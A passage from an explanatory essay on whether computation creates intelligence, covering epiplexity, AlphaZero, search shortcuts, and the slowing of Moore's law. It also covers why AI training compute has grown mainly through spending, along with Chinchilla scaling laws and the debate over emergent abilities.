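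Yudkowsky's story follows the same pattern. His scientists learn a lot from very little evidence, but a whole civilisation has to spend ten years thinking about each picture to do it.

### What can computation add?

Information theory appears to favour extraction. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, examine a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X some data about it, and Y anything that a computer produces from X alone. Then:

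I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose W is the result of a coin toss and X is a witness's report, which is right 90 per cent of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits about the toss. If someone else relays the report correctly 90 per cent of the time, the relayed version is right 82 per cent of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. Relaying the report without error would preserve all 0.53 bits, but no processing of it could add more information about the toss.

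The theorem does not account for how long a computation takes. For example, 8,051 is the product of exactly one pair of primes, so in the theorem's sense anyone who sees the number already has complete information about both. They still have to find the primes, and dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) gives the answer, 83 × 97, on the 23rd attempt. This computation adds no information about the primes, but the information can't be used without it.

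Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the learner's limits into account. Imagine sending a dataset X to someone in two parts. The first is a program P that captures the patterns, and the second contains whatever details the program fails to predict. The program must run within a time limit T. Among the programs that do, P* is the one that minimises the total length:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

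The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed for the leftover details. The length of P* is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with that time limit can find. The second term, measured with P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that looks random to such a learner.

Cryptographers believe that some programs can stretch a random 100-bit seed into a million bits that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and would find only 100 bits of information in the output. An observer with limited time sees almost a million bits of noise with practically no structure, so for that observer a short calculation has created a huge amount of randomness.

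Calculation can also create learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The three rules are equally short and take equally long to run. The models mastered rule 15 almost at once, because there was little to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly and learned a lot of structure.

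A model with enough compute could predict rule 54 by applying the rule 48 times, but one with less has to learn which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. In another experiment, models learned more about rule 54 as their compute increased, until they passed a threshold and switched to what was probably the simple step-by-step method. On this account, much of what we call understanding substitutes for calculations that a mind lacks the resources to do. The researchers add that such a switch is unusual, and that more compute normally reveals more structure in natural data.

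Researchers trained models on the same chess games in two formats. One gave the moves first and then the final board, while the other gave the board first, so the model had to work out which moves might have led to it. The second format was harder to predict, but models trained on it learned more structure and later judged positions more accurately. Both groups learned from the same games, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence is simply a property of the data.

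Epiplexity can only be estimated, because nobody can search all possible programs. The estimates are based on how neural networks learn, and the quicker method relies on a rule of thumb. A high value doesn't guarantee that the structure it measures is useful for any particular task.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the hardest example to reconcile with the view that intelligence can come only from data. DeepMind's program learned chess from the rules alone, with no human games, and became better than any person. For each position, a neural network generated candidate moves and estimated who would win. A search then used this output to examine positions several moves ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated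 over millions of games.

The rules of chess and the training method are both short, but Finzi and colleagues point out that the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, almost none of which is new under classical information theory. The network doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because an observer with unlimited time could work out perfect play from the rules, but the inequality has no bearing on how anyone with a real computer learns to play well.

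The pseudonymous essayist hohoda, in *Compression Is Intelligence*, treats the same case as extraction, arguing that the strategy was always implicit in the rules and that self-play used computation to extract it. Finzi and colleagues say that computation created the information. The choice between these descriptions depends on whether a consequence exists before anyone has worked it out. Mathematicians have argued for centuries about whether they invent or discover theorems, and the chess example won't settle it. Under either description, AlphaZero needed thousands of hours of computation on Google's specialised chips, and knowing that the strategy was implicit in the rules wouldn't have reduced that.

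AlphaZero complicates the word "slow". One commenter on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* recalled that the program could rediscover some 400 years of chess theory in an afternoon. Elsewhere in the discussion, OMN maintained that several million games of Go count as a lot of processing. That is a fair answer, but it means that "slow" refers to the number of steps rather than the elapsed time, since enough fast chips can get through centuries' worth of steps in hours.

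### A hidden program

Identifying a program from its output can require little data but a lot of computation. Suppose the program consists of 30 bits, so there are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, candidates. If a wrong candidate matches each bit of output about half the time, 30 bits of output leave about one wrong candidate on average. After 40 bits, the chance that any wrong candidate remains is about one in a thousand, so a little more than 30 bits of output is enough to identify the program.

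A blind search for the program runs the candidates one after another. At a billion tests a second, running every 30-bit candidate takes about a second. Identifying a 60-bit program requires only 30 more bits of evidence, but the search takes a billion times as long, or about 36 years.

Finzi and colleagues measured something very similar. They ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells, hid some of the starting cells from a language model and trained it to predict the result. The compute it needed to reach the best possible score grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as you would expect if the model was in effect trying every combination of hidden cells and discarding those that didn't fit.

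However, the work can also be done in parallel. A billion computers could divide up the 60-bit search and finish in about a second. This weakens OMN's claim that a system must build its inferences one after another, at least for problems that split up so cleanly. Developers do spread their training runs over many chips.

Structure in the program helps the observer much more than extra machines do. If the program consists of ten-bit blocks that each control a separate part of the output, the observer can solve one block at a time, with 1,024 candidates for each.

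| Length of program | Blind search | Tests if blocks are separate | Time if blocks are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1 second | 3,072 | 3 millionths of a second |
| 40 bits | 18 minutes | 4,096 | 4 millionths of a second |
| 60 bits | 36 years | 6,144 | 6 millionths of a second |
| 80 bits | 38 million years | 8,192 | 8 millionths of a second |

Structure can help even when the parts can't be checked one at a time. Suppose each bit of output shows whether a known selection of the program's bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. The output is then a set of simultaneous equations, and the school method of eliminating one unknown after another solves 60 of them in roughly 60³, or 216,000, elementary steps. Similarly, anyone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) without trying any divisions.

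Shortcuts like these are the best reply to the construction view. They help even with finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, OMN's example of a problem that takes a great deal of work. Programs that exploit the geometry of real maps have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. Neural networks also depend on a shortcut, backpropagation, which makes it unnecessary to try every possible setting of the weights. No computer could try them all, because a network with a million weights would have 2^1,000,000 possible settings even if each weight could take only two values.

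Networks can also learn shortcuts on their own. In an easier version of the hidden-cell experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol set the odds for the next. They gave the model only some of the odds. It learned to estimate the rest by counting how often one symbol followed another, which the program that generated the sequences did not do.

When a commenter suggested that some clever approximation might let ideal inference run with little computation, OMN agreed that approximations help, but answered that a system still has to know which one to use. That knowledge has to come from somewhere. This answer preserves the principle that intelligence has to be constructed, but the principle sets no minimum on the effort needed to find the next shortcut. Finding one may take decades or an afternoon, and once one person has found it, everyone else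 can copy it with almost no effort.

### What each view predicts about pace

Blind search gives the most pessimistic forecast, because doubling a computer's speed lets it find a program only one bit longer in the same time. If speeds doubled every two years, the program a computer could find in one second would grow from 30 bits to 60 in 60 years, so a billionfold increase in computing power would only double the program's length.

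Stored knowledge improves the forecast, because if each shortcut makes the next one easier to find, progress can speed up even with a fixed supply of chips. The construction view therefore allows for acceleration, as long as big improvements can be traced to spending on training or experiments. Scaling laws attempt to measure how much improvement each unit of spending brings.

Supporters of extraction disagree about whether progress requires new data. Rao suspected in 2023 that models were already about as smart as their training data allowed, which would mean that progress stalls until someone finds richer data. Yudkowsky thinks that existing evidence supports far more conclusions than people have drawn from it, so a better reasoner could make large advances without new data.

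Rao's ceiling now looks doubtful. Models that train on automatically checked problems learn from their own attempts, much as AlphaZero did, and the AI proofs that count against LeCun's argument also count against Rao's. As hohoda notes, mathematics, programs and games can supply new examples indefinitely. Rao could answer that the proofs were already latent in the axioms, but a ceiling that high wouldn't help us predict the pace of progress. A leap of the kind Yudkowsky imagines remains possible in principle, but, as the hidden-program example shows, it would require finding a new shortcut for a problem that has one.

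Both sides accept that evidence limits what any mind can infer, and that real minds fall well short of that limit. They also have reason to expect progress at different speeds in different fields, as Kelly's objection to "thinkism" implied. A valid proof settles a mathematical question without new observations. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), written by a theoretical physicist for Science 2.0, argues that physics is different. Physicists already have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity but lack an experiment to decide between them. Another theory from an AI system, however elegant, would be one more untested candidate.

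AI systems can gather some evidence for themselves. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test in which ARIA, the British research funding agency, built five virtual worlds with invented laws of nature. Each world had about five rules, and AI agents had up to 24 hours to discover them by running experiments. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the invented chemistry. In ecology, genetics and physics, neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three. The scores are generous, since they count each model's best result out of three attempts and don't penalise wrong rules. Still, the agents couldn't have remembered invented laws, so they had to gather evidence by experiment and reason from it. The experiments were simulated, and gave results far faster than most real laboratories could.

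## Has Moore's law ended, and why has AI compute grown faster than it?

If building intelligence takes computation, the pace of AI depends partly on how quickly computation gets cheaper. For decades, people usually judged this by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are tiny electrical switches that chips combine to do arithmetic. Moore's law has slowed, but the compute used for the largest AI models has grown much faster than a doubling every two years, mostly because companies have spent more money.

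### Moore's observation and Dennard's rule

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the most economical number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. Putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper until too many chips came out faulty, but the number at which that happened kept rising. Moore expected the doubling to continue for ten more years, reaching 65,000 components per chip. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years, which reduces growth over a decade from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

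More components don't by themselves make a chip run faster. The speed came from a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974, which engineers now call Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses is roughly:

P = C · V² · f

Here C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to switch the transistor, V is the voltage, and f is how many times a second the transistor switches. Suppose engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of its old value and cut the voltage by the same factor. C falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49, while the shorter distances let the transistor switch about 1.4 times as often. Multiplying these factors gives about half the original power. The transistor also takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many, each running about 40 per cent faster, without giving off more heat.

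In the mid-2000s the voltage stopped falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt cut from the threshold at which it switches on. At around one volt, further cuts would have wasted too much power. If V stays fixed in the example, each smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so fitting twice as many into the same space doubles the heat. Chip makers kept shrinking transistors but mostly stopped raising clock speeds. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz version of its Pentium 4 in 2004, and two decades later most desktop processors still run at 3 to 6 gigahertz.

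### Where Moore's law stands in 2026

Whether Moore's law has ended depends on whether you count transistors per chip or per piece of silicon. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Its Rubin chip of 2026 has 336 billion, or 4.2 times as many after four years, which is almost exactly Moore's rate. But Rubin consists of two joined pieces of silicon, each about as large as the printing machines allow. Each piece has 168 billion transistors, only 2.1 times as many as the H100, so the count per piece now takes about four years to double.

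The newest manufacturing process offers even less. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" process in late 2025. It promises at least 15 per cent more transistors on a typical chip than its 3-nanometre process, which is about two years older. (The names are labels. Neighbouring transistor gates are still more than 40 nanometres apart.)

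The cost per transistor, which was Moore's original concern, has roughly stopped falling. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but press reports put a 2-nanometre wafer (the silicon disc that chips are cut from) at about $30,000 and a 3-nanometre one at $20,000 to $27,000. If the 2-nanometre wafer holds 15 per cent more transistors, each transistor costs between 3 per cent less and 30 per cent more than on the 3-nanometre wafer.

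AI developers care more about price-performance, the amount of computation they get per dollar. Epoch AI divides the combined speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The result grew by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then jumped when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A three-year average that includes such a jump is weak evidence of a trend. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), price-performance has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32 per cent a year. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, is equivalent to 41 per cent a year, so the price-performance of AI chips hasn't clearly grown faster.

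These prices also include profit. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, based on Epoch AI's figures. But Google's price is what it pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's is what customers pay Nvidia. Stronger competition could therefore make computation cheaper without any improvement in transistors.

### How AI chips got faster without faster clocks

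An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that work through varied instructions quickly. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia first designed for video games, has thousands of simpler cores that do the same operation on different numbers at once. Neural networks suit this design because most of their work is multiplying large grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 takes a billion multiplications and produces a million results, each of which can be computed independently. Since 2017, Nvidia's AI chips have also included circuits dedicated to multiplying small grids.

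Designers also gained speed by using less precise numbers. A 32-bit number can take over four billion values and a 4-bit number only 16, but neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the calculations a chip can do per second, so going from 32 bits to 4, which is three halvings, gives about an eightfold gain. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains had been made by 2025, and it's hard to see many more halvings following, since a 2-bit number has only four values. Epoch's 49 per cent excludes these gains because its measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, so a developer who switched to numbers with fewer bits over those years gained more than that.

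Slow memory can hold back a chip even when its arithmetic is fast. To generate one token with a model that has 70 billion one-byte weights, the chip has to read every weight from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so this takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. A chip serving a single user would spend over 99 per cent of its time waiting for data. Operators reduce this waste by serving many users with each pass through the weights, and chip designers place stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, right beside the processor.

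A count of FLOP doesn't capture improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The growth in agent capacity matters for reasoning models, whose users benefit from every extra token the hardware can generate, but it is a weaker guide to how fast training is growing.

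Developers also link more chips together. The simplest way to split up a training run is to give each group of chips a copy of the model and different examples to work through. After every step, the groups average their proposed changes to the weights, so slow links delay the whole run. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* reports that Google used 800 GPUs for a notable training run in 2016, and that Meta used 16,384 H100s for its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024. By 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading machines had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much power as a medium-sized city.

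### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Faster chips are only one source of such growth. For models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold.

Those factors multiply to 3.65, but the same models' compute grew 4.17-fold a year. Most of the gap comes from missing data, since developers often disclose the number of chips for one model and the length of the training run for another. Among models with all three figures, the product of the three grew 4.27-fold a year. Developers may also have kept their chips busier. In the 22 models with data, the share of a chip's top speed that training used rose about 1.1-fold a year.

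Separating growth in spending from growth in calculation per dollar shows more clearly what Moore's law contributed. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year and calculation per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth in compute, close to the measured fivefold. The 3.5 already includes the effect of longer runs, because Epoch AI calculates each run's cost from the time it occupies the machines. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, so spending per month of training has grown 2.5-fold a year (3.5 divided by 1.4).

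Since the factors multiply, I used logarithms to work out each one's share. The share for price-performance, for example, is ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5.2, or 24 per cent.

| Factor | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation per dollar | 1.49 | 7.3 | 24% |
| Length of training runs | 1.4 | 5.4 | 20% |
| Spending per month of training | 2.5 | 98 | 55% |
| All together | 5.2 | about 3,900 | 100% (rounded) |

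Developers got thousands of times as much compute after five years, but better price-performance would have given them only about seven times as much if spending and run length had stayed fixed. The price-performance figure starts in 2023 and the others in 2020, so the periods don't match exactly. Epoch AI's longer-run price-performance figure of 1.35 would lower the product to 4.7 and the share from cheaper computation to 19 per cent.

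Moore's law accounts for only part of that share. If twice as many transistors always meant twice as much calculation per dollar, Moore's rate of doubling every two years would account for a fifth of the growth in training compute. The rate for Nvidia's recent chips, doubling every four years, would account for about a tenth. Both figures are too high if transistors are no longer getting cheaper.

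Older data also suggest that spending is the main cause. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. For models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, the largest expenses were chips and staff. Because some of the money goes to staff, a budget can grow without buying a proportional amount of compute.

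Training compute has grown at a roughly steady rate since 2010, following something close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the growth over that period at 4.1-fold a year and Epoch AI puts it at 4.4-fold, only a little below the fivefold annual growth since 2020. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months, or growing nearly elevenfold a year, but that pace didn't last. If AI abilities have started to improve faster, faster growth in total training compute is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason.

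### A forecast from 2021

In December 2021 the pseudonymous writer Veedrac published the essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*. Veedrac disputed the view, common at the time, that chips had nearly stopped improving, that much larger machines would be uneconomical and that AI therefore couldn't advance much further by scaling. Veedrac argued that earlier announcements of the end of Moore's law had been false alarms, and that people should want better evidence before believing the next one. Veedrac expected transistors to follow the industry's published roadmap until about 2028, but warned that such roadmaps had been wrong before.

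Veedrac was right on the main question of whether scaling would continue after 2021. At fivefold a year, training compute has grown about 3,000-fold since the essay appeared. The essay also described an imaginary computer made of 100,000 wafer-sized processors, which would have needed roughly two gigawatts, about as much as the largest solar farms of the time produced. That scale no longer looks fanciful, because five years later the largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt. Their builders mostly used ordinary-sized chips with fast links between them.

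Rising transistor counts contributed less to the growth in AI compute than a reader of Veedrac's essay might have expected. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip when Veedrac was writing, had 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Six years later, Rubin has 168 billion per piece, about three times as many, while Moore's law would have given eight times as many. AI compute outpaced Moore's law mainly because companies became willing to spend more on it.

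A commenter on the essay made a more precise forecast about energy, giving a 65 per cent chance that chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, with a factor of two coming from better transistors and five from circuits for low-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020. At that pace, the gain from 2021 to 2028 would be about sevenfold. But the threefold figure compares the chips at the same precision. If the B200 uses 4-bit numbers and the A100 uses 16-bit ones, the gain is already more than tenfold. The forecast therefore looks good if gains from lower precision are counted, as they were in the forecast.

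### What could slow the growth

The most distant limit on computers' energy efficiency comes from physics. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Another commenter on Veedrac's essay estimated that computers used about a thousand times that minimum. If efficiency kept tripling every four years, closing that gap would take about 25 years. Engineers couldn't close it completely, because moving data along wires takes energy and a switch that uses the minimum makes too many errors. Computers that never erase anything could avoid Landauer's limit in principle, but so far exist only as small laboratory devices.

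Electricity is a nearer problem. A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State at its peak. More efficient chips haven't reduced the total. Epoch AI finds that calculation per watt and calculation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so power demand rises roughly in proportion to spending on chips. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so a company has to commit to the power long before it knows how good its next models will be.

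The supply of chips depends on very few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC uses them to make nearly all the leading chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI thinks was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

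The largest training runs are growing faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Leaving out the effect of longer runs, the computing power they use at any moment grows about 3.6-fold a year, so their share of the supply rises by over 40 per cent a year. That share can't rise forever, but it still has room to grow. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and most large developers can still outbid other users.

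China has the electricity for AI but not the chips. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by Ben Cottier, uses satellite pictures to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The researchers used the number and size of the cooling units to work out how much heat the buildings can shed, then how much power they use and how many chips they probably contain. They checked the power estimate against the site's substation and backup generators.

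Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists the result as 170 megawatts of power for the computers, a cost of $6.4 billion and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. Cottier puts that at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest known. The exact share is uncertain because Epoch AI gives two figures for Colossus 2. Its list of record holders gives the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, which fits Cottier's 7 per cent, while its dashboard gives 1.5 million, which would make the share about 5 per cent.

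Huawei needs about 113,000 of its own chips to match those 81,000 H100s. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article about the report on the Spanish technology site Xataka, cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. On that estimate, a Chinese data centre would do only 40 per cent as much computation as an American one with the same power supply. Huawei can't make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, largely because American export controls restrict its access to foreign memory and the best manufacturing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But by then each gigabyte will support nine times as much computation in Nvidia's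 chips as in Huawei's, up from nearly three times.

Making training runs longer will soon stop helping. A developer who wants a model ready by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor g each year, a run of L years achieves an amount of training proportional to L · g^(−L), which is greatest when L = 1/ln g. Epoch AI assumes that price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. A run of 18 months would achieve about 30 per cent less. On current trends, runs will reach the best length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Developers would then need even more chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

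The remaining factor, spending, has contributed most to the growth in AI compute and would be the hardest to sustain. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would have a successor costing over $500 billion in five years. Companies are still increasing their budgets quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. But in June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page showed that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

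In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI judged that the industry could probably overcome each of the bottlenecks the report examined, including power and data, in time to keep compute growing until 2030. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, commissioned the report. The forecast also depends on investors continuing to pay, which they will do only if the models earn enough. If spending and the length of training runs both stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, which ties time horizons to compute, a seven-month doubling time for those horizons would then eventually lengthen to about 28 months.

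## What does more compute buy?

Developers spend more on training every year partly because they can estimate beforehand what the extra compute will do. They rely on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and compute. The formulas predict that more compute will reliably improve a model, but that each further improvement will take much more compute than the last. Since 2024, developers have also put more compute into reinforcement learning and into letting finished models reason for longer, where the returns are harder to measure.

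### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text. They measured each model's loss, its average penalty per token on text it hadn't seen. Changing the ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few per cent. Size, data and compute mattered much more than the network's shape, and the loss followed a power law in each of them, provided the other two weren't limiting performance.

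Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the output by the same proportion. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Doubling the compute therefore cuts the loss by 3.4 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to train bigger models. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

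In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. They traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It is usually lowered gradually so that a run ends with fine adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run and measured the loss of short runs partway through it, before the fine adjustments. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

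### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can always know how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these terms are, while a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

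Hoffmann and colleagues built DeepMind's Chinchilla to test their advice. It has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with ten times the compute can multiply both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.2.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
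|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so each reduction is smaller than the last. If compute grew fivefold a year from Chinchilla's level, the loss would fall by 0.053 in the first year, 0.041 in the second and 0.033 in the third. Ord, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, adds that inputs can't grow exponentially forever, so gains from this source will last only for a limited time.

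The formula's constants are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. This was partly because the exponent b had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The original paper's error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500.

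The new fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. It gives losses of 1.97, 1.92 and 1.89 for the first three rows of the table, so the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.05 instead of 0.07. The new fit supports the practical advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

A newer revision changes the formula itself. Adding separate terms for size and data assumes that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss more than this predicts. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power k, which they fit to the data:

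L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

They tested both formulas on runs larger than any used for fitting. The average error fell from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent on their own training runs, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent on another team's. An error of 5 per cent on a loss of 1.9 is nearly 0.1, which is larger than the improvement from the first tenfold increase in the table. A formula with a small percentage error can therefore still mislead a developer about whether a larger model is worth the money.

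### Small falls in loss, large gains on tasks

A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 raises the probability that the model typically gives to the right next token only from 14.4 to 15.5 per cent. Scores on tests of ability can change much more.

Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Its loss on a collection of web pages was only 3.5 per cent lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it got 32.4 per cent of answers wrong, almost a fifth fewer than Gopher's 40 per cent. It did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee improvement on every task.

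The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. If one token in fifty is the answer to a sum, and the whole improvement in loss comes from those tokens, an average fall of 0.072 means a fall of 3.6 on the answers. That makes the correct answer 37 times as likely, so a model that was right 2 per cent of the time would now be right 73 per cent of the time. Real improvements are less concentrated, but the average still doesn't show which tokens they come from.

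Long tasks magnify small improvements too. If any mistake ruins a 50-step task, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish only 8 per cent of its attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will finish 61 per cent.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argue that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models, even though the loss falls smoothly.

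In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains their argument that a measure such as xⁿ can make ordinary progress look abrupt, especially with only a few models on the chart. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. As accuracy per token (x) rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the score (x¹⁰) rises from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 per cent. Marking each token separately would show steady improvement.

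*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that some smooth measures don't track the ability they are used to measure. One of them, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question and the right answers spread evenly among them, a model that always gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75. One that always gives the first option 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each scores 1.02 on average. A model that switched from the second pattern to the first would therefore appear to improve without having learned anything about the questions.

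The paper concludes that some abilities do appear only once the pretraining loss falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains when performance is measured on a continuous scale. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes another explanation, that these abilities combine memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt).

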